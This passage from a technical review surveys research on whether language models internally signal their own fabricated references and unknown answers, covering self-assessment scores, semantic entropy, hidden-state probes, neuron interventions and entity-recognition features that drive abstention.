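| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

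Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it could answer. General difficulty alone would not explain this, so the score contains some information about the particular model. The gap is only about six percentage points, however, and much of the rest of the score may reflect general difficulty.

It is unclear how well current models would do on these measures. Post-training made the 2022 models look badly calibrated, although a simple rescaling of their probabilities mostly fixed this. In a later comparison using 2023 chat models, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698. The valid-or-invalid test by Xu and colleagues used newer models but recorded verdicts instead of probabilities. The 2022 results show that self-assessment can work on questions with short, checkable answers, but they are weak evidence about how a chatbot in 2026 would assess its own bibliography.

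### Semantic entropy

The comparison on 2023 chat models comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature* that turns the repeated question into a general measure of uncertainty. Entropy is a standard measure of how widely probability spreads over different possibilities. Applied directly to a model's text, it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, and the model would look unsure when only its wording varied. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings:

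1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers sampled ten answers.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A second language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

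If *x* is the question, *s* is an answer and C₁, C₂, … are the groups, the last two steps are

P(Cᵢ | x) ∝ Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in Cᵢ

SE(x) = − Σ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x), summed over the groups

Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the researchers averaged over each answer's length before adding the probabilities together. Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. For those models, the share of answers in a group can be used in place of the group's probability, and this simpler version worked about as well.

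Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the authors of one fixed title. Four answers name one team, three name another, two name a third, and the last names someone else. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If nine answers name the same team and one names another, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats. Ten identical answers would give zero, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Raising *e* to the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. For the nine-to-one split, that number is about 1.4.

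The example also shows why asking only three times, as in the 2023 experiment, can mislead. A model that gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 will give the same answer three times in a row one time in ten (0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.1), so an invented title can look consistent by chance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems. They used six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which does not group the answers by meaning, scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of questions that were not in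 its training data. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when the questions are new.

They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They broke the biographies into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim might answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions repeatedly. Semantic entropy picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, although the two methods had worked equally well on GPT-4's book and article titles.

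The grouping step can separate answers that agree. A model dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Lists of authors can cause the same mistake, because one answer may give every name and another only the first. Entailment doesn't hold in both directions between these answers, so the method would count them as different meanings. The overlap score that Agrawal and colleagues used gives partial credit when lists share some names.

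A bigger problem is that semantic entropy only makes sense for questions with one right answer, and "Name a paper on this subject" can have many. If a field has fifty real papers and a model can name them all, ten requests will produce about nine different titles. The entropy will be close to its maximum even though every answer is right, whereas it would be zero for a model that repeated one invented title ten times.

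Naser gave ten models the same request for references three times. Of the citations that appeared in at least two runs, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared only once. Repetition is therefore a useful sign that a reference is real, but a single appearance doesn't prove that it is fabricated. The true share of real works among the one-off citations is probably higher than 28.6%, because his main analysis rejected near matches. These made up 58% of the rejected citations, and when he used a model with web search to check 75 near matches, it found that 71 were genuine.

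P(IK) has the opposite weakness. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so it will seem to know the answer fairly well when it is only guessing. Asking who wrote a work with a given title avoids both problems, since a real work has one set of authors.

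### From inconsistency to doubt

Repeated answers can show whether a model has settled on an answer, but not whether the answer is true. If GPT-4 had attributed a nonexistent book to Hillier and Lieberman in all ten answers, the semantic entropy would have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a misconception from its training text. Detecting such errors therefore requires other evidence.

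Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes them as a sign that the model has no stable belief. This fits the measurements at least as well as the claim that the model doubts itself. A person can have no idea who wrote a book without ever having considered whether they know. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested, but "don't know they know what they don't know".

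Sampling answers to the same question ten times estimates a set of probabilities that the model computes in every session. If the model is unsure who wrote the work, its probabilities for the first author's name are already spread out before the software picks a token. A single session therefore contains the spread, at least for the next token. This weakens the objection that the inconsistency is not a signal inside the model because only a researcher who compares several sessions can see it. Repeated sampling cannot show whether anything in the model uses the spread, however. The text that the model continues from contains only the chosen name, with no record of how probable the alternatives were.

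### When the doubt arises

Uncertainty that a model shows when asked about a reference may not have been present when it wrote the reference. When GPT-4 wrote "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", the first four words were the title of a real book, and only the last three made it an invention. The later question gives the model the whole title at once. Because the input is different, the model computes different hidden states, and these may contain a signal of uncertainty that the earlier ones did not.

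The wording of the later question may also create some of the doubt. Two of the three direct questions described the reference as the work of a language model or an assistant, which is itself a reason for suspicion. This cannot explain the AUROC, because equal suspicion of every title would not help to tell real ones from invented ones. A model that answers "no" is judging the title, not admitting that it made the title up. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, language models typically have no explicit way to tell text they wrote from text that someone else gave them.

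The same weights produced both answers, with no further training in between. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how people infer from this that the model contains enough information to avoid the hallucination but does not use it when generating.

I think this reply rebuts the claim that the model lacked the information, but it doesn't settle whether the model doubted the title while writing it. A model's weights let it compute many things that it isn't computing at any given moment. Someone who can multiply 17 by 24 doesn't have 408 in mind until they do the calculation. GPT-4 likewise had the means to recognise that many of its titles were invented, but its answers to the later questions don't show that it had done so by the time it wrote the titles.

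P(IK) is better evidence about timing, because the model produces the score before it writes any of its answer. If the score is accurate, information about whether the model can answer is available in advance. Applying this to citations is difficult for two reasons. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to produce the score, so the untrained model may not have computed anything like it. Also, the trivia questions had definite answers, while a request for five references on a topic has many acceptable ones.

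The second difficulty applies to titles more than to the rest of a reference. Once the model has written a title, the question of who wrote the work has at most one right answer, like a trivia question. A model could therefore be certain about a title as it writes it, then uncertain about the authors. If so, it could still stop, or say that it isn't sure the work exists. To test this, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states as it writes, for instance with probes that predict semantic entropy without asking the question again.

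## What hidden states show about fabricated references

A probe uses the hidden states that a model computes for the reference itself, so a follow-up question cannot have caused the uncertainty that the probe detects. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper on lying is an early example. According to *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states from true and false statements, and the network could tell the two kinds of statement apart.

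In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues studied answers that models had written themselves and found that the signal is concentrated at the tokens of the answer itself, such as a name or a date. Naboulsi cites AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 for the team's probes on three sets of questions, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Jannik Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer instead of sampling ten. Liu, Tang and Tung, in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), compared such a probe with repeated sampling on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. On questions like those in the probe's training data, repeated sampling detected errors with an AUROC of 0.790, and the probe scored 0.761. On trivia questions from a different collection, the scores were 0.917 and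 0.769. The hidden states from a single answer therefore contain some of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals, but the probe recovers much less of it when the questions differ from its training data.

### Building and testing a probe

To build a probe for references, researchers train it on some labelled references and test it on the rest.

A language model computes each hidden state only from the current token and the text before it. Researchers can therefore save an answer, run exactly the same text through the model again, and recover the hidden states the model had while writing it.

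Researchers who look for signs of fabrication in hidden states have to choose which tokens to use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the phrase "born in 2002", in which only the last two digits may be wrong. Averaging over the whole phrase would dilute a signal that appears only at those digits. Using the highest token score preserves the signal, but gives a long phrase more chances to score highly by accident.

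A careless split between training and test data can make a useless probe look good. If a model cites "Attention Is All You Need" in 50 answers, a random split might put 40 copies in the training set and ten in the test set, and the probe could label those ten correctly just by recognising the paper. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting references by topic, and Naboulsi by splitting them by question. Neither method removes the risk completely. For example, Chen and colleagues' topics include both self-supervised learning in general and self-supervised learning for vision, and a well-known paper could appear under both.

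A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can find patterns that are only coincidences. To measure how well a probe does by chance, researchers can train one on shuffled labels and test it against the real labels.

### Errors in each part of a reference

Chen and colleagues asked nine open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for references on 50 topics in computer science. They used eight citation styles and asked for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time. This produced about 108,000 references, or 12,000 per model. When the catalogue did not fully confirm a reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for it. Two human experts agreed with 93% of the resulting labels in a sample of 200.

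Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part of a reference. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 15 references at a time, it got the author names right in 13.1% of them, the venue in 38.6%, the title in 40.2%, the year in 40.6%, and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, in 53.5%. Author names may have scored lower partly because a list of names has more chances for error than a year does. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy, but the first two references in a list were more accurate than the later ones. Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning seemed to reduce accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got the entire reference right 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary chat version.

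The probes that Chen and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct predict whether a part of a reference is wrong, not whether the cited work exists. The training labels do not separate fabricated citations from citation errors, because incorrect author names get the same label whether the model attached them to a real paper or an invented one.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 when tested on the same part of a reference they were trained on. But when the researchers tested a probe on a different part, for example by applying one trained on titles to the tokens of author names, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing.

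This failure is bigger than it may seem because errors in different parts of a reference tend to occur together. If every reference with the right authors also had the right title, then at the error rates above, a perfect detector of wrong titles would have an AUROC of about 0.84 for wrong authors, even without any information about the authors themselves. If Qwen's hidden states carried a persistent signal that a reference was made up, and that signal had the same form throughout the reference, a probe trained on titles should have detected it at the authors' names. The results give no sign of such a signal. Probes on Mistral-Small-24B also worked within each part but transferred noticeably better between parts, so how separate these signals are depends on the model.

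The layer at which a probe works best gives a clue to what it detects. For authors, the AUROC rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46 of 64. For titles, it peaked at 0.888 in the last layer. These gains suggest that later layers add some information, though most of the signal is present early on. For years, the AUROC peaked at 0.830 at layer 2 and then fell. By layer 2, the model has done little more than combine each token with its neighbours, so the probe may be relying on the year itself. Xu and colleagues found that references with recent dates were far more likely to be invalid, so a probe could do well by learning that "2024" is usually wrong and "2012" is often right. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their probes with a classifier that sees only the text, but they do not report such a comparison.

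They also wanted to find out whether the model had already committed to an error before writing it, but their design cannot show this. They reformatted each finished reference with a tag around each part and saved the hidden states for that part's tokens, including any wrong words. The probes therefore show only that the model processes right and wrong parts differently once they are in its input.

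### Changing neurons

To find out whether activity inside the model contributes to these errors, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that were more active in wrong references. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, and uses it to scale a fixed list of weights, which it adds to its layer's output. They measured a neuron's contribution relative to the whole output:

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

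Here *a* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *y* is the output of the layer's feed-forward part, which contains these neurons, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has about 1.77 million feed-forward neurons. For each part of a reference, the researchers used 20 random halves of the data to train a classifier that ignores most neurons. They kept the neurons that the classifier used in more than 60% of these runs and whose activity predicted an error. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met both criteria.

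They then had the model write new references with the chosen neurons switched off or their activations multiplied by four. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random neurons. The table gives the share of references in which the targeted part was correct.

| Part | Unchanged | Chosen neurons off | Random neurons off | Chosen neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
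| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the chosen neurons improved titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references. Each title percentage has a standard error of about four points, so a gain of this size could easily be chance.

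The comparison with random neurons is also weaker than it looks. For titles, the chosen neurons come out 23 points ahead, but 16 of those points come from the damage done by switching off random ones. That is surprisingly large damage from losing at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons. Chen and colleagues tested the difference across the five parts, left out venue because it was essentially tied, and got p = 0.062. With four pairs, their test cannot produce a lower value, since (½)⁴ = 0.0625, so even a huge effect could not have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is therefore not significant, but it is not good evidence of no effect either.

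Amplification had a much larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. When the researchers amplified the title neurons, accuracy fell for every part of the reference. The share of references with the right authors fell to zero, and the share with the right DOI fell to 2.4%. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so making any equally active neurons four times stronger might also have disrupted the model's recall. Amplifying the DOI neurons gave better evidence of a specific effect, because DOI accuracy fell from 54.6% to 38.1% while accuracy rose for titles, authors, years and venues. The experiments make it plausible that some of these neurons contribute to errors, but they don't show that the model has an internal signal of fabrication, whether or not such a signal affects its output.

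### A probe for invented works

Naboulsi's labels track more closely whether a work exists, because they count flawed citations of real works as real. The probe reads Tülu-3-8B's hidden states over the tokens of each citation, with the same prompt and preceding text as when the model wrote it. This makes the experiment more relevant than Chen and colleagues' to what the model computes while writing. But the probe averages over the whole citation, so it cannot show where in the citation the signal appears.

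If a model has one signal for falsehood, a probe trained on ordinary statements should also detect invented citations. To test this, Naboulsi first trained a general probe on 4,026 true and false statements, built from science questions and from questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.947 on similar statements it had not seen.

The general probe scored 0.434 on 4,587 citations from Tülu-3-8B, 2,363 of them fabricated. This score is within the range expected by chance, since twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625. It is therefore not good evidence that the probe learned the distinction in reverse, even though it is below 0.5. The choice of layer doesn't explain the low score either, because the general probe never scored above 0.528 at any layer.

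Naboulsi then trained a probe on half the citations and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions. This probe scored 0.886, so the hidden states contain information that separates many invented citations from real ones, although the general probe could not detect it.

Harder questions lead to more fabrication, so a probe might only be detecting difficulty. To check, Naboulsi measured how often Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for Tülu-3-8B, gave any citation in four attempts at each question. A probe trained to predict this measure scored just 0.522 at separating fabricated citations from real ones. The citation probe still scored 0.895 on questions about obscure works and questions with no real answer.

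This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but the measure is crude. It has only five possible values, and the base model gave a citation in just 21% of its answers overall. How often the model cites may reflect its habits more than the difficulty of the question.

Splitting the data by question still allows other shortcuts. Naboulsi asked each question with four different instructions, including one that asked for citations and one that encouraged the model to admit uncertainty. Both halves of the data contain all four instructions and questions about law, medicine and other research. The fabrication rate depends on the instruction, and the hidden states may well encode the instruction. A probe could therefore score better by detecting the instruction or the subject instead of anything about the citation. Testing it on an instruction or subject absent from its training data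 would help rule this out.

The study also has practical limits. Naboulsi had planned to use the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, but had no budget left and only a 12 GB graphics card. Even the 8B model had to run with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so its hidden states only approximate those of the model that wrote the citations. The labels depend heavily on another language model that searched the web, because database checks alone agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. A single annotator produced those human labels, so we don't know how often two people would agree. These limits give Naboulsi more reason not to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

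### Names, dates and citations in long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested larger models on text closer to what people ask chatbots for. The models wrote long, detailed answers about science, famous people and court cases, and some prompts were designed to produce references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date, citation and similar detail, and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained a probe to score each token as the model wrote the answer, and gave each detail the highest score among its tokens.

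On Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. That version is a better detector but weaker evidence about the original model, since training might create a new signal. The 0.87 score, obtained without adjusting the model, shows that Llama-3.3-70B already had a signal that a simple probe could detect.

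A probe trained on these labels might partly learn to detect obscurity, because the researchers counted a detail as hallucinated when a search found too little information about it. A real but obscure paper could therefore be labelled as invented. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 42 of 50 cases. In a separate test with deliberately altered Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

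Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by another. They take this to mean that probes pick up fundamental patterns of hallucination rather than something specific to one model. This is useful for building detectors, but it complicates the claim that a model's hidden states register its own fabrications. The model being probed did not produce the other model's text, so the signal may reflect how unfamiliar or implausible the text is to that model. The probe could be detecting the same thing in the model's own text, rather than a record of having invented it.

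### What a text classifier can find

If a probe's signal comes from the wording, a program that sees only the text should detect it too. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six collections of questions and answers. In four of these, the model's prompt contains the answer. On one of the four, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the right and wrong answers reached an AUROC of 0.98, and their own probe scored 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

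This flaw does not affect the citation studies, because their probes work on references that models wrote without seeing the right answer. But it may help explain why Naboulsi's general probe failed. Many of its training statements came from TruthfulQA, on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored 0.69 using wording alone. A probe that learned how misconceptions are typically worded would have few cues to use in a bibliography.

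The paper's strongest evidence for a real signal comes from HaluBench, where models write freely. A probe like Azaria and Mitchell's had an AUROC of 0.91 there with Llama-3.3-70B. However, the paper reports the text-only comparison as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another, so it is unclear how much the hidden states contribute.

Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Many researchers count an answer as wrong when it shares too few words with a reference answer, so a long, correct answer can be marked wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares such labels with the judgements of GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human annotators. For Mistral-7B's answers to Google searches, the model's confidence in its own wording detected errors with an AUROC of 0.852 under the word-overlap labels and 0.584 under GPT-4o mini's. Simple measures of answer length did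 about as well as some elaborate detectors. None of these detectors was a trained probe, but a probe trained on word-overlap labels could also learn to rely on answer length. Chen and colleagues and Naboulsi avoid this problem by checking whether works exist.

Li and colleagues tested more directly how much hidden states add to everything else observable about an answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descriptions of software weaknesses and hacking techniques and asked for each one's code in a standard catalogue. An invented code is much like an invented DOI or docket number. For comparison, they used the prompt, the text of the answer, the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and the consistency of repeated answers.

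| Model | Everything except hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |

An AUROC of 0.944 is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than it looks, because adding the hidden states improved detection by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The models could still contain signals of fabrication, since the comparison already included token probabilities, which are internal signals too. The catalogue is also small and fixed, and the same codes could appear in training and test data. A classifier given only Qwen's codes scored 0.983, probably because it could learn which ones exist. Li and colleagues cannot estimate how it would do on new codes, whereas a bibliography on a new topic is full of unfamiliar titles.

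Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions, where the answer offers fewer such clues. The gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, although Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the comparison included the model's full explanation, not just the option it chose.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that hidden states contain information that the text does not. Their detector combines hidden states with other internal measurements, such as token probabilities, and hidden states were by far the most useful input. They trained detectors on questions that require several steps of reasoning and tested them on simpler questions from three other collections. Text-only classifiers came within a few points of their own detector on familiar kinds of questions, but did much worse than it on the hardest new ones.

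### Why probes fail on new material

Probes often fail when the material changes. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, found that his probes did not transfer between three standard tests. A probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five collections. But when Liu and colleagues tested a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's, it scored 0.795 on familiar kinds of questions and between 0.785 and 0.889 on the three new collections. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on short answers after training on long ones, but those trained on short answers did not work well enough on long ones.

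One possible explanation is that models have no general internal signal for falsity. The clearest evidence is Naboulsi's general probe, which detected false statements very well but did not detect invented citations at all. However, the probe's failure does not prove that no such signal exists. Training a probe finds whatever combination of hidden-state values best separates the examples. If the false statements also differ from the true ones in wording, the probe may rely on the wording and miss a general signal that would have worked on citations.

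Another explanation is that a model has several local signals. One might appear when it fails to recall who wrote a paper, and another when it completes a title with common words from the field. Suppose the hidden state were just two numbers, with author errors raising the first and title errors raising the second. A probe for author errors would put all its weight on the first number, so it could work perfectly on authors while doing no better than chance on titles. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen. For Mistral-Small-24B, the signals for different parts of a reference would have to overlap more.

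A third possibility is that probes mostly detect format. The general probe was trained on single statements, while the citations came in the middle of longer answers, and Naboulsi accepts that format may be part of the reason for the failure. If so, the new format must have removed or masked whatever the probe relied on. Shifting every hidden state by the same amount would not be enough, because it would add the same constant to every raw score and leave the ranking unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

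Format alone does not easily explain why some probes transfer. Liu and colleagues' probes worked on new collections where text classifiers failed, which suggests that hidden states contain information about whether a short factual answer is right. For references, local signals are currently the best explanation, though some of the scores probably come from dates, subjects and prompt wording. A stronger test would be to train one probe on many kinds of statements, then compare it with a text-only classifier on references from a subject that neither had seen.

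Local signals would also change what knowledge we could attribute to a model. A model with a general signal for falsehood would come close to knowing that the title it was writing was false, while a model with a signal that appears when it has no authors to recall for a title would be closer to detecting that an answer is missing.

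## How recognising a name stops a model from abstaining

The best evidence that a model uses an internal signal of not knowing an answer comes from questions about named people and things. Ferrando and colleagues studied how the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 affect whether the models abstain and how they recall facts. Researchers at Anthropic then traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to explain why the model credited a scientist with a paper he did not write.

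### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had each model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born or who directed a film. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. The labels therefore depend on each model's answers, so a player with a long career can still be labelled unknown for Gemma 2 2B. They are also approximate, since a model might guess a city's country from its name, or have learned about a song but not the facts tested.

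The researchers then saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, which is the first point where the model has the whole name to work with. To split these hidden states into features, they used sparse autoencoders that others had already trained for every layer. Each one computes a list of activations *a* from a hidden state *x*, then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

a = JumpReLU(x·W + b)

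x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + c

Here *W*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers, and each *d* is the direction of one feature. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every nonzero activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens, so researchers can look at the few places where a feature is active and ask what they have in common.

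For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed a separation score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for detecting known names. Subtracting in the opposite order gives its score for detecting unknown names. A feature might work for athletes and fail for songs, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the top one. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

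In Gemma 2 2B, a small change to a name can switch which of the two chosen features is active. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Features in the early layers were more specialised, while those that worked for all four categories appeared in the middle layers. A likely reason is that by the middle layers the model has assembled the complete name but has not yet retrieved much about it. Early attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens, gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Later heads, including two in layers 18 and 20, fetch facts about the name and move them to the end of the prompt.

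### What the features respond to

Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models could hardly have learned. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13% in the same models. Some new songs share a title with an old one, which would account for part of the error. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, so an inactive unknown-entity feature doesn't show that the model knows the song.

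Familiar names are also easier to predict, token by token, and the features might only be tracking that. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's activation with the probability the model gave the token, and found no correlation above 0.067. This doesn't rule out predictability as an explanation for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, which is active on only 0.6% of tokens, because a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all text. If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it is on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. For the unknown-entity feature in the same model, the correlation was zero, so predictability is a poor explanation for that feature.

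### Steering Gemma and Llama

The sparse autoencoders were trained on base models, which have not learned to abstain the way a chatbot does. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect abstention in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by asking it 100 questions about unknown names. They steered the model by adding a vector with about twice the norm of the hidden state at the end of the name and at the markers that follow the question.

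The unknown-entity feature produced near-total abstention in all four categories. The opposite intervention, altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction, sharply reduced abstention. This second result is in some ways better evidence, because it doesn't depend on pushing the hidden state far outside its normal range, and it shows that much of the model's ordinary abstention needs this direction.

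The known-entity feature had a much smaller effect, reducing abstention only slightly over the 100 questions. It could still make the model invent facts, as it did for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player about whom the unmodified model abstained.

Steering can have uneven effects, as in one series of answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. With the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, although his name comes from the basketball data, and at 1,200 its reply began with a meaningless word fragment.

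The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity feature increased abstention and removing it reduced abstention, but adding the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention. For these models, there is good evidence that an unfamiliarity signal promotes abstention, but little evidence that recognition prevents it.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training reused a mechanism the base model already had. Telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones helps a base model because it has to predict different text after each.

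### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far and copies information mainly from those that receive the most. To find the heads that matter for recall, the researchers copied hidden states from a prompt with a known name into one with an unknown name and measured how far this restored the right answer. One such head, in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, extracts words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

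Heads of this kind attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared both features with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect was significantly larger than that of only one random feature, though the second-best unknown-entity feature did much better.

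An unfamiliar name may therefore make a model both more likely to abstain and worse at recall. If something else prevents the model from abstaining, it will answer with less information from the name.

### A feature that precedes wrong answers

A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers. They used the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B and left out every question on which it abstained. They took the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's turn, before the model had written anything. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. The test covered only films, cities and songs, because the model abstained on almost every question about players. Gemma 2 9B had similar features.

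In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements about things nobody has disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It also raises the probability of words related to the unknown. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), it required no extra training of the model, so the model was already computing this information about its coming error. But the experiment tested whether the feature predicted errors, not what happened when it was steered, so we can't tell whether the feature was too weak to cause abstention or had no role in the decision.

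### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for Haiku's neurons, then drew graphs showing which active features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a particular word. Because the graphs describe the replacement model rather than Haiku itself, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Haiku.

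One of the test questions is about Michael Batkin, a made-up athlete. Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It had just as little information about him when a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, but its response was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. They receive input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model tends to abstain by default in a chat. A group of "unknown name" features further strengthens the "can't answer" features, and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

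When asked about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which correspond to Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity features. These features weaken the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so Haiku doesn't abstain.

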